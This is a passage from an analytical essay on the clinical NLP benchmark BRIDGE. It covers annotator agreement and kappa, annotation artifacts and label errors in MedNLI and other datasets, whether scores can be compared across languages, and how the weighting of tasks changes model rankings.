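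The readers agree on 90 of the 100 notes. *Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* considers 90% agreement high when it is not adjusted for chance. That figure is misleading here because 85 of the 90 are notes that neither reader marked. Two people who each marked 10 notes at random would also agree on most of the 100.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

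$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each reader marks 10% of the notes, so by chance both would mark a note 1% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time. That makes $p_e$ 0.82:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. According to *SemClinBr*, computational linguists usually call 0.8 or more good and 0.67 to 0.8 tolerable, so these two readers fall well short. Their F1 is also low, at 0.50, because treating one reader's answers as the reference for the other's gives 5 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives.

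Kappa also has weaknesses. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) point out that researchers rarely report how they calculated chance agreement, and that kappa becomes very sensitive when chance agreement is above about 0.5. If the two readers had shared six notes instead of five, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.56.

In extraction tasks, kappa and F1 are almost the same because a long note contains thousands of possible phrases, most of which neither annotator would mark. If two annotators each marked 10 phrases out of 10,000 and had 5 in common, kappa and F1 would both be 0.50. This is why researchers often compare a model's F1 directly with the annotators' agreement.

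### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Low agreement between readers makes a model's score hard to interpret. If a model gets an F1 of 0.50 against Reader A, it may have misread many of the notes, or it may have read them exactly as Reader B did.

Many researchers assume that no model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen looked for evidence for this assumption and found none. They found six papers describing 20 systems that exceeded the agreement between annotators, including one that identified medical terms in clinical notes. Because they were looking for such systems, their findings show that a system can exceed human agreement but not how often this happens.

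A model can agree with each of two annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator makes random errors on 10% of yes/no questions. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled items partly at random, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each. On new items, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. The model did better because it always chose the more probable label, while the annotators sometimes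 chose the other one.

However, the model could score below the annotators' agreement when it lacked information that they had used. The models in BRIDGE are at a similar disadvantage when they are given no solved examples, because they have not learned from the annotators' labels as the simulated model did, so they are less likely to exceed the annotators' agreement.

Low agreement between annotators is still a useful warning, since higher agreement tended to go with higher scores across all the systems Boguslav and Cohen examined (rank correlation 0.51). But agreement between individual annotators can understate the quality of the final labels, because many teams settle disagreements by vote or ask a senior annotator to decide.

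### Agreement in BRIDGE's source datasets

Several of BRIDGE's Chinese tasks come from CBLUE, where three to five experts annotated each sample. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators, and found values of about 0.9 for five of six sets of annotations. They had rejected work from experts who failed the training or did badly on control questions, which probably raised these values.

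The three trained non-experts who provided CBLUE's human baseline did much less well on two of the datasets that BRIDGE uses. These are their F1 scores against the expert labels:

| Dataset | Individual scores | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIP-CDN (matching diagnoses to ICD-10) | 60, 69, 62 | 63.7 | 65 |
| CHIP-CTC (sorting clinical trial criteria into 44 categories) | 73, 75, 80 | 76.0 | 78 |

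Taking a majority vote among the non-experts helped very little, although it should have removed many of their errors if those were random. This suggests that they often made the same mistakes or didn't know the same rules. So even when experts agree closely, an outsider may not be able to work out the expected answer, and a model that sees only a short prompt is in much the same position.

MedNLI, the English inference dataset, has no agreement figure because only one person annotated each example. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, attributes this to limited time and resources. BRIDGE's documentation mentions that DialMed's annotators checked their consistency with Cohen's kappa but doesn't give the result.

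Agreement can be much lower when annotators must mark exact phrases. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-TM*, a collection of clinical trial publications outside BRIDGE, annotators worked in three rounds and measured their agreement on individual terms with F1.

| Round | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Second | 0.548 | 0.741 |
| Third | 0.599 | 0.760 |

By the third round, exact agreement had doubled, but only to 0.60. A model with an exact F1 of 0.60 on these terms would agree with one annotator as closely as the other annotator did. On a dataset where the annotators' agreement was 0.95, a model with the same score would agree with an annotator much less closely than the other annotator did. BRIDGE's table of tasks lists the language, specialty and average length of each task, but not the agreement between its annotators. Adding that figure where the original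 teams published it would take little work and would help readers interpret the scores.

### Clues that give the answer away

Correct labels can still make a poor test. To build MedNLI, physicians read a sentence from a patient's medical history, called the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. People who write hundreds of such sentences tend to fall into habits that a program can learn. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) calls the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

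Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple classifier on the physicians' sentences without the premises. If those sentences held no clues to the label, the classifier would have been right a third of the time, but it got 62.6% of the test items right. Herlihy and Rudinger traced the clues to three habits in the physicians' writing. The table illustrates these habits with sentences a physician might write about the woman in the invented note, whose history is "AF, T2DM". The last column shows how often sentence pairs that fit each pattern had the label associated with it.

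| Sentence | Label | Habit | Share with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a heart rhythm disorder | Definitely true | Replace a specific term with a general one | 45% |
| She is obese | Possibly true | Add a plausible cause | 58% |
| She has a normal heart rhythm | Definitely false | Claim that everything is fine | 84% |

Most of the patients in MedNLI had been in intensive care, so a sentence that reports a normal finding is usually false. A model can often label such a sentence correctly without reading the patient's history.

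Herlihy and Rudinger then used an algorithm to separate easy items from difficult ones. On the difficult items, the classifier was right only 40% of the time, barely better than the 37% it would have got by always choosing the most common label.

These clues affect two of BRIDGE's four NLI tasks, because RuMedNLI is a Russian translation of MedNLI. They probably inflate BRIDGE's scores less than the classifier's 62.6% suggests, because the classifier learned the physicians' habits from 11,232 labelled examples. A model given no solved examples could benefit from those habits only if the dataset was in its training data or if it made similar guesses anyway. DeepSeek-R1's average of 87.6 on the NLI tasks is also far above the classifier's score. Running BRIDGE's models on MedNLI with the premises removed would show how much the clues help, since any accuracy clearly above 33% would have to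 come from something other than reading the history.

### Wrong labels, defensible disagreements and unstated rules

When a model's answer differs from the reference, the model may be wrong, but there are three other possible explanations, each of which calls for a different correction.

| Explanation | Example from the invented note | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The annotator marked chest pain as present, although the note reads "Denies CP" | Correct the label |
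| Experts could defend either answer | The doctor wrote "?CHF" but started treatment, so heart failure could be "possible" or "present" | Accept both answers |
| The annotators followed a rule that the prompt omits | The guideline excludes durations, so "SOB" is correct and "SOB x3d" is not | Add the rule to the prompt |

Experts could tell these cases apart by answering the same item without seeing the label, some with only the prompt and others with the full annotation guideline. If the experts with the guideline agree on a different answer, the label is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, more than one answer is defensible. If they reproduce the label but the experts with only the prompt do not, a rule is missing from the prompt.

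Defensible disagreements may be common when annotators mark phrases in a text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), reviewers manually checked passages that language models had marked as errors or propaganda in non-medical texts. The passages they judged correct overlapped only 24% with those that human annotators had marked, or 51% by a more lenient measure. The reviewers also checked 108 of the human annotations and judged only 45% of them correct, about the same as for the models. Scoring the models against the human annotations would have counted many reasonable answers as errors.

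Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers usually treat differences between annotators' labels as noise because they assume there is one true answer. Benchmark builders can avoid this assumption by recording several answers. In BioCreative, a competition that included finding gene names, annotators could list alternative phrases that also counted as correct (*Exploring the boundaries*). BRIDGE could do the same for extraction, although someone would have to write the alternatives.

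Unstated rules are easier to fix, and the gains from solved examples suggest that they are common. The prompt for CHIP-CDEE, a Chinese task on clinical findings, names the edition of ICD-10 that the annotators used. CodiEsp's coders followed the 2018 Spanish coding manuals, but its prompt doesn't mention the manuals or the year. A model that gives a code from another edition could lose credit for a diagnosis it identified correctly.

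### What audits have found

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent audit of a medical benchmark. It examines MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's case and calculates a medical score, such as stroke risk. GPT-4 extracted the facts behind each reference answer, and a script did the calculation.

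Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test answers five times each without seeing the originals. They accepted a new answer when at least four of the five runs agreed, or when three agreed and another came close. Of the 887 new answers accepted, 286 differed from the original or indicated that the case did not contain enough information. They concluded that at least 27% of the original labels were likely to be wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

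Ye and colleagues then chose 50 of the cases where the new and original labels disagreed most, and three physicians worked out the answers, one physician per case. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, and the original labels matched 20% of the time. Those percentages apply only to these highly disputed cases.

Four leading models, tested in February 2026, scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones, so around half of their apparent errors disappeared. However, Gemini produced nearly all the corrected labels, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get credit for them. The comparison also leaves out the 160 cases on which the Gemini runs did not agree, which were probably among the hardest.

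In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model labelled patients' records for sensitive diagnoses. A human reviewer checked the 186 positive labels that rested on symptoms alone and reversed 118 of them (63%). Here too, the labels checked were suspicious ones, so the error rate across all the labels was probably much lower.

Neither rate applies directly to BRIDGE, because a language model produced the labels in both studies, whereas most of BRIDGE's come from human annotators or hospital records. But human annotators also make mistakes, which can carry over into later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces wrong labels in general benchmarks partly to errors that builders had copied unchanged from older datasets. A wrong label in MedNLI would probably count against a model twice in BRIDGE, which includes both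 the English version and a Russian translation. The closest evidence for extraction comes from general rather than clinical benchmarks. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports substantial errors in every public benchmark it reviewed for answers in a fixed format.

Whether wrong labels change a ranking depends on where they occur. Suppose a random share *e* of the labels in a yes/no task is wrong. A model that is right with probability *a* then has an expected score of:

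$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better model still scores higher.

Annotation errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of models. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a photograph. The original errors were unevenly distributed between "yes" and "no" labels, and some of the top-ranked models fell to the bottom after the correction. Similarly, if annotators of a clinical benchmark regularly overlooked drugs mentioned late in long notes, models that overlooked the same drugs would score higher than models that found them.

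### Annotate everything again, or audit a sample?

Re-annotating all 1.4 million samples in BRIDGE would not have been realistic. At five minutes per sample, reading each one once would take about 118,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work. Only the 138,472 test items directly affect the scores, but even those would take nearly seven years. The work would also require clinicians who can read nine languages between them, and one reading per sample would not be enough to distinguish a wrong label from a defensible disagreement.

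Auditing a sample would take far less time. If two clinicians each checked 100 random test items from every task, the work would take about 1,450 hours in total, less than one person's working year. Finding 10 wrong labels among a task's 100 items would put its true error rate at roughly 5% to 17%. That estimate is too imprecise to correct a model's score, but it is enough to identify datasets with serious problems.

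Wu and colleagues could also look for suspicious labels as Ye and colleagues did. They already have answers from 95 models to every test item, so they could send clinicians the items on which the strongest models agree on an answer that differs from the reference. This would find more errors per hour of review than random checking. They would still need the random sample, because the targeted check would not show how common errors are and would miss items where the models and the annotators made the same mistake.

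Every solved example is worth checking. There are only five per task, or 435 in total, and each one appears in the few-shot prompt for every model and every test item in its task, so a single wrong label could cause errors in the answers of all 95 models.

Auditing the labels would matter most for tasks on which models already do well. DeepSeek-R1 missed about 12% of the NLI items, so if 5% of the labels were wrong, those labels could account for up to two-fifths of its apparent errors. The same rate of wrong labels would explain little of the much lower NER scores, so for those tasks clinicians would do better to find out which annotation rules the prompts left out.

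## Can scores be compared across languages?

BRIDGE has different tasks in each language, so its averages by language depend heavily on which tasks those are. Without solved examples, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.7 on the Russian tasks and 46.4 on the English tasks. MeLLaMA-70B, which Wu and colleagues describe as English-centric, also scored much higher in Russian (51.8) than in English (35.8). These differences do not establish that either model reads Russian notes better than English ones.

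### Different languages, different tasks

Suppose a model scores 80 on every classification task and 40 on every extraction task, whatever the language.

| | Classification tasks | Extraction tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 3 | 1 | 70 |
| Language B | 1 | 3 | 50 |

The model is equally good at both languages, but it scores 20 points higher in language A.

The mix of tasks in BRIDGE is at least as uneven. In the table below, "label" covers classification, similarity and NLI. The last column gives the estimated score DeepSeek-R1 would get in each language if it matched its benchmark-wide average on each type of task.

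| Language | Tasks | Label | Extraction | Coding | Free text | Actual score | Estimate from task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| Chinese | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 44.6 | 41.9 |
| Spanish | 14 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Japanese | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 34.7 | 45.5 |
| German | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Russian | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
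| French | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 41.4 | 33.4 |
| Norwegian | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Portuguese | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 61.0 |

These scores correct for what looks like a labelling error in the supplement's table of scores by language, where the headings for Chinese, French, German and Spanish appear to be over the wrong columns. The main text names Qwen2.5-72B as the best model in French, for example, but the table puts its winning score under Spanish. Reading the columns in alphabetical order of the languages' English names resolves this mismatch and several others. It also changes Gemini-2.5-Flash's average across languages, weighted by number of tasks, from 43.5 to 44.9, close to its published overall score of 44.8. Under the printed headings, DeepSeek-R1's Spanish score of 28.1 appears as its Chinese score.

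If scores depended only on task type, Russian would have the highest score and Spanish the lowest. This estimate is partly circular, because the average for each task type includes the language's own tasks. The problem is worst for coding, where seven of the eight tasks are Spanish and none are English. The low coding scores could therefore reflect the difficulty of coding, of Spanish clinical text or of these particular datasets.

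DeepSeek-R1 did better than the estimate in German and Norwegian and worse in Japanese, but those differences don't measure its command of the languages either, because tasks of the same type vary in difficulty. Two of the Norwegian tasks use sentences that average 16 words, while the English task on drugs and side effects uses records of more than 2,000 words.

Guessing also scores higher in some languages than in others. Two of the three Portuguese tasks have two possible answers, so random answers would average about 33 across the three. Guessing would score close to zero in German and Norwegian, where every task is extraction.

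### MedNLI and its Russian translation

BRIDGE has one pair of tasks with the same content in two languages, MedNLI and its full Russian translation, RuMedNLI. In both, the model judges a second sentence against a line from a patient's history. Each version has 1,421 test items, averaging about 25 words.

Wu and colleagues report that all the models did better in English, and they interpret this as a consistent loss of performance outside English. Their tables group scores by task type, language, specialty and stage of care, so they do not show how large the gap was on this pair.

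A result that holds for 95 models is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not identify the cause. All the models were tested on the same translation, so a badly translated item could lower every model's score.

*RuMedBench* (2022) introduced the Russian version along with other Russian medical tests. Its developers ran each text through two automatic translation services, found the results poor, and had a human corrector compile the final wording. The corrector adapted drug names and abbreviations, converted Fahrenheit to Celsius and feet to metres, and replaced blood group letters with the numbers used in Russia.

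The labels came from the English version, so a small translation error can make a label wrong. Suppose the history reads "Denies CP at rest" and the second sentence is "She has no chest pain". The right label is neutral, because she might have pain on exertion. If the translation drops "at rest", the second sentence follows from the first, but the reference label is still neutral, so a model that reads the Russian correctly would be marked wrong. Translation can also make an item easier, for example by spelling out an ambiguous abbreviation, so it could raise or lower scores overall.

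Another possible explanation is that models may have seen the English original in training. *MedNLI* (Shivade, 2019) appeared on PhysioNet in October 2019, and its translation, *RuMedNLI* (Blinov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2022), appeared there in April 2022. Users need approved credentials for both, so a developer is less likely to have collected either by accident. Still, the English items have had longer to spread through papers and other training sets.

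Wu and colleagues looked for signs of such exposure by cutting test items off at up to five points and asking models to continue them. They flagged an item if the model reproduced the next five tokens exactly at three or more of those points. Most tasks showed little sign of exposure. The method is less suited to MedNLI because the last cut comes after 30 tokens, and many MedNLI items are probably not much longer.

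The remaining explanation is that the models are worse at Russian, which is very plausible for small models and those trained mostly on English. To separate this from translation errors, researchers could carefully translate the Russian items back into English and run the models again. If scores returned to their original English level, the Russian translation probably preserved the content needed to answer the items. If scores stayed low, translation errors would be the more likely cause. New items that physicians wrote in both languages would remove any advantage from earlier exposure.

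### What language are the instructions in?

BRIDGE keeps the original task description in some languages, but the surrounding template is always in English. For RuMedNLI, the task description is in English too. Wu and colleagues chose English because all the models support it and handle it well. This keeps the prompts uniform, but the Russian task then tests whether a model can follow an English instruction about a Russian text and return an English label. A hospital in Oslo might well write its prompts in Norwegian, and a model could do better or worse with them. BRIDGE does not run the same notes with translated instructions, which would show the effect of the prompt language.

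Some evidence on instructions in languages other than English comes from outside medicine. In *M-IFEval*, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight models from the GPT-4o and o1 generation followed instructions that a program could check, such as writing a set number of sentences. They wrote 115 prompts in Spanish, 235 in French and 172 in Japanese, and compared the results with those from an existing English test.

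| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 70.4 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 |

Much of the drop in the Japanese scores came from instructions that exist only in Japanese. On the types of instruction shared with the English test, o1 scored 84.8 in Japanese, close to its English score. The models had much more trouble controlling individual characters. On average, they succeeded only 14.3% of the time when told to avoid katakana, one of the Japanese scripts, and never when told how often to use the Spanish letter "ñ".

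BRIDGE's templates, with their field names and semicolons, are more like the shared instructions, so strong models can probably follow them in these languages. This is uncertain for smaller models and less common languages, because the published valid rates are averages over all 87 tasks.

### Tokens, word counts and local conventions

Dussolle and colleagues suggest that tokenization might explain the trouble with characters. A token is often several letters long, so most models do not handle each letter separately. Tokenization can also put some languages at a disadvantage because developers usually build the list of tokens from largely English text, so the same note tends to take more tokens in Russian or Thai. A prompt with five solved examples may then exceed a small model's input limit in one language but not in another. BRIDGE's results do not separate this effect from a model's knowledge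 of the language.

A program that calculates ROUGE also has to divide text, but written Chinese has no spaces between words. The terms for chest pain (胸痛) and abdominal pain (腹痛) share one of their two characters, so a program that compares characters gives half credit for confusing them, while one that compares words gives none. By default, the rouge_scorer library discards everything except unaccented Latin letters and digits, which would leave nothing of a Chinese answer and reduce the French word "œdème" to "d" and "me". Wu and colleagues presumably changed this for Chinese, but they don't explain how in their description of the metrics. A ROUGE score of 20 in Chinese therefore may not mean the same as a 20 in English.

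Countries also code and write their records differently. Two of the Spanish tasks use ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for procedures, detailed systems that the United States developed and Spain adapted. The Chinese coding task matches short diagnoses to a Chinese version of ICD-10. A model equally good at Spanish and Chinese could score very differently on these tasks because they use different codes and give it different amounts of text to search.

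### Holding the questions constant

The most direct solution is to use the same items in every language and have experts check the translations. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 English items from nine datasets, including MedNLI, and started from machine translations into eight languages. One medical expert corrected each translation where necessary, and another checked the result. Twenty-three physicians and other medical experts in nine countries and regions worked on the 9,000 items over two years.

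They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the multiple-choice and NLI questions. Average accuracy was lower than in English for every other language:

| Language | Average loss against English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

In BRIDGE, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 10 points higher in German than in English and 18 points lower in Spanish. With parallel items, by contrast, German and Spanish scores were both slightly below English scores. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, but BRIDGE's uneven mix of tasks is a much better explanation for its large gaps than the languages themselves.

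Individual models differed widely from the averages. The five proprietary models were right 79% to 84% of the time across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while none of the others exceeded 60%. The three models with medical training still scored 14 to 21 points lower in those languages than in the six for which more digital text exists.

### How much does the translation matter?

Chen and colleagues also ran the models on the uncorrected machine translations. On MedNLI, the experts' corrections raised average accuracy by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili, after an adjustment for changes in the English scores. Translation errors can therefore lower accuracy on this dataset by about as much as the average loss for German or Spanish.

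People had corrected the RuMedNLI translation, so its remaining errors probably lower scores less than those in a raw machine translation would. If a strong model lost two points in Russian, the translation could plausibly be the main reason, but a 15-point loss by a small model would almost certainly reflect a real weakness in Russian or an advantage from having seen the English items.

Other figures on the effect of correction are harder to interpret. Scores in Zulu changed by an average of 5.8 points, although the experts altered only 1.1% of the words. That average ignores whether a score rose or fell, so random changes add up instead of cancelling out. The six multiple-choice and NLI datasets also average only about 100 items each, so a single changed answer moves a model's score on one of them by about a point. Some of the apparent effect in Zulu may therefore be noise. The average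 change in English was only 0.2 points, but that figure lets rises and falls cancel.

### Free text needs a common standard too

Scores on identical questions can't be compared across languages if the grading varies by language. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade answers to open-ended questions, then compared its grades with those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Japanese, Chinese and Thai.

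| Language | Experts' average (1 to 5) | Model's average | Model's grade within one point of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% |
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% |

The experts rated the Japanese answers much higher than the Thai ones, while the model graded them about equally. Each language had different experts, who may have differed in strictness, so their averages aren't a perfect standard either. But a half-point gap between two languages could clearly come from the grader.

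The problems were more basic in Swahili and Zulu. The grading model marked 17% of Swahili answers and 31% of Zulu answers as being in the wrong language or mixing languages. Such an answer would get a much lower overlap score, even if its advice were good.

### Fifteen languages from one set of health pages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) kept the source material constant instead of translating finished questions. It used pages from MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. GPT-4o wrote a question from each English passage. It was then given both passages to write the version in the other language, so it could take medical terms from the professional translation. Two clinicians reviewed the questions for medical content, and 22 native speakers checked samples of the language. The benchmark has 28,800 items in 15 languages,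 and each of its 18 tasks has the same number of items in every language.

One task tested whether a model declines to answer when unsure. The prompt included an instruction to do so, and the score was the percentage of cases in which the model declined instead of giving a wrong answer.

| Model | Russian, Vietnamese, Bengali | Swahili, Hausa, Nepali, Somali |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7 | 84.0 |
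| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 65.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.7 | 24.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini abstained about equally often in the first group, but Phi-4-mini almost never abstained in the second. A hospital that tested Phi-4-mini only in Russian would not detect this difference.

Another task tested whether a model's answer stayed the same when the prompt introduced a risk factor and then ruled it out. DeepSeek-R1's average similarity score fell from 0.75 in languages with plenty of digital text to 0.68 in those with the least. This result is less clear, because the scores came from an automatic measure that may work less well in Somali or Hausa.

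Neither benchmark tests how models handle ordinary hospital notes in these languages. CLINIC draws mainly on information written for patients. HealMed consists mostly of exam and health questions, and only its short MedNLI extracts come from hospital records. Scores could fall further on notes full of local abbreviations.

### Which comparisons are sound?

Comparing models within one language is sound when they do the same tasks. GPT-4o scored 54.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.2 on the same Norwegian tasks, so the mix of tasks cannot explain the difference. The comparison applies only to those tasks, all of which use invented text.

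A model that ranks well in one language may not rank well in another. In the instruction-following test, GPT-4o was the best of the eight models in English but fifth on average across Spanish, French and Japanese. A hospital should therefore compare models in the language of its records.

Comparing scores across languages requires parallel items, well-checked translations and a metric that works the same way in each language. Accuracy on fixed labels is much more consistent across languages than ROUGE or a model's grades. Even when all three conditions are met, a lower score in one language may partly reflect the translation.

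Comparing how much each model's score drops between languages is more informative, because every model faces the same translation errors. In *HealMed*, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B had overall accuracies of 65.0% and 65.3%. But Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, while Gemma-3-27B scored only 9.7 points lower. Both were tested on the same translations, so poor translation is very unlikely to explain the 17-point difference. Publishing each model's scores on MedNLI and RuMedNLI would allow the same analysis for Russian. If all 95 models dropped by about the same amount, the translation would be the likely cause, but if the drops varied widely, the models would probably differ in their command of Russian or their exposure to the English items.

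### Native or translated tests?

A test written or collected in each language can cover what a translation misses. In the instruction-following test, the ten instructions with the lowest scores were all specific to one language, so a translation of the English test would have contained none of them.

Medical vocabulary raises a similar problem. A Thai clinician told Chen and colleagues that doctors there keep many technical terms in English because they have no authoritative Thai translation. A Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms but kept English for scans and common laboratory tests. These are only a few people's views, but they suggest that a complete translation into Thai could be accurate and still differ from how Thai doctors write. Notes from Thai hospitals would contain the mixture of Thai and English that doctors actually use.

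The main disadvantage of native tests is that their scores have no common scale. If a model gets 60 on notes from a Thai hospital and 70 on notes from a German one, the Thai notes may simply be harder. Native material is also scarce. Translation provides the same items and labels in many languages at a much lower cost, but the translated items still reflect medical practice in the place where they were written. RuMedNLI, for example, is in Russian but describes patients from a Boston hospital.

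A benchmark could combine the two by adding a small set of expert-checked parallel items to the native tasks in each language. The parallel items would support comparisons between languages, and the native ones would help hospitals choose a model. The 846 test items from Russian-speaking clinicians' notes are probably more useful to a Moscow hospital than RuMedNLI's 1,421, even though only RuMedNLI has an English counterpart.

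## What does an overall score mean, and how far can a ranking be trusted?

BRIDGE's overall score has the same weakness as its language averages, because it combines very different tasks. Wu and colleagues give each of the 87 tasks a score from 0 to 100 on its main metric, then take the plain average. DeepSeek-R1 averages 44.2 without solved examples. That number doesn't measure any single ability, since a ROUGE score of 40 would be excellent on most of the free-text tasks, while an accuracy of 40 would be worse than guessing on a yes/no task.

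### What goes into a score of 44.2

The table splits DeepSeek-R1's overall score by task type. The last column shows how many of the 44.2 points each type supplies.

| Task type | Main metric | Tasks | Score | Points supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Accuracy | 23 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| NER | F1 | 19 | 46.2 | 10.1 |
| Event extraction | F1 | 20 | 30.6 | 7.0 |
| NLI | Accuracy | 4 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
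| Summarization | ROUGE | 5 | 33.8 | 1.9 |
| Semantic similarity | Accuracy | 3 | 35.9 | 1.2 |
| Question answering | ROUGE | 5 | 16.1 | 0.9 |
| Normalization and coding | Accuracy or F1 | 8 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

Classification makes up about a quarter of the tasks but supplies 41% of the points. A perfect score on NLI, the model's best task type, would raise the overall score by only 0.6 points because there are only four such tasks.

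A model could therefore gain one point overall by improving its F1 by 4.6 points on every NER task, or its ROUGE score by 17 points on every summarization task. Two models can also reach the same total in different ways. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 44.2 overall, but GPT-4o scored 12 points higher on semantic similarity and slightly lower on both kinds of extraction.

### Why the leader depends on the weighting

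In a plain average over tasks, a task type with many tasks counts more than one with few. The number of tasks of each type depends mostly on which datasets earlier researchers released, not on hospital work. Wu and colleagues also published averages that weight task types, languages or stages of care equally. The table shows those averages for four of the strongest models, including Qwen3-Next-80B in thinking mode.

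| Averaged over | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks | **44.8** | 44.2 | 44.2 | 43.9 |
| 8 task types | 40.5 | **42.2** | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| 9 languages | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.6 | **48.2** |
| 6 stages of care | **46.2** | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

Three models lead in at least one row. Gemini-2.5-Flash ranks first in the average over tasks but only about fourth in the average over task types, because of three semantic similarity tasks. It scored 30.2 on them, while GPT-4o scored 47.9. That gap lowers Gemini's average relative to GPT-4o's by 0.6 points when all 87 tasks count equally and by 2.2 points when all eight types do. Without semantic similarity, Gemini would also lead the average over types, by 42.0 to 41.4.

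The semantic similarity score is a poor basis for deciding which model is best. The task is scored by accuracy, which gives no credit for near misses, so a model that ranked the sentence pairs perfectly but always rated them one step too low would score almost zero. A measure that gave credit for near misses might rank the models differently.

Gemini's 0.6-point lead over GPT-4o in the average across tasks comes from its better extraction scores. Those scores alone would put it 1.5 points ahead, but semantic similarity reduces the lead by 0.6 and small differences on the other five task types reduce it by another 0.3. GPT-4o scored higher on five of the eight types. Gemini's advantage is therefore relevant to a hospital that wants drug and problem lists, but not to one that wants to sort radiology reports into categories.

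Averaging over languages also distorts the overall score. Norwegian has three tasks and English has 35, so each Norwegian task counts almost 12 times as much as an English one, even though all the Norwegian text is invented.

A hospital could avoid the problem by setting its own weights, or by looking only at scores for the relevant task type. Six different models lead the eight task types, and GPT-4o is not one of them. The best model at classification, gpt-oss-120b, ranks 37th overall, and the best at summarization, Gemma-2-27B, ranks 32nd. A buyer who considered only the top ten would miss both. Gemma's lead is weak evidence too, though, because summarization has just five tasks.

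### Is 44 on BRIDGE worse than 92 on an exam?

Wu and colleagues contrast DeepSeek-R1's 44.2 on BRIDGE with the 92 that a separate study reported for it on US licensing-exam questions. They call the discrepancy "sobering" and say it highlights the limitations of current models in clinical applications. Mass General Brigham's press release wrongly credited one model with both 92 on exams and "44.8%" on BRIDGE. The 92 belongs to DeepSeek-R1 and the 44.8 to Gemini-2.5-Flash. Medical Economics (2026) repeated the two numbers and concluded that they indicated "limited practical language understanding".

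The 92 is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly, but the 44.2 is not a percentage, so the 48-point difference does not measure how much ability a model loses when it moves from exam questions to clinical text. Some of the difference comes from ROUGE, which is low even for good replies, and some from annotation rules that the prompts leave out. Giving DeepSeek-R1 five solved examples raised its overall score to 51.4 without adding to its medical knowledge.

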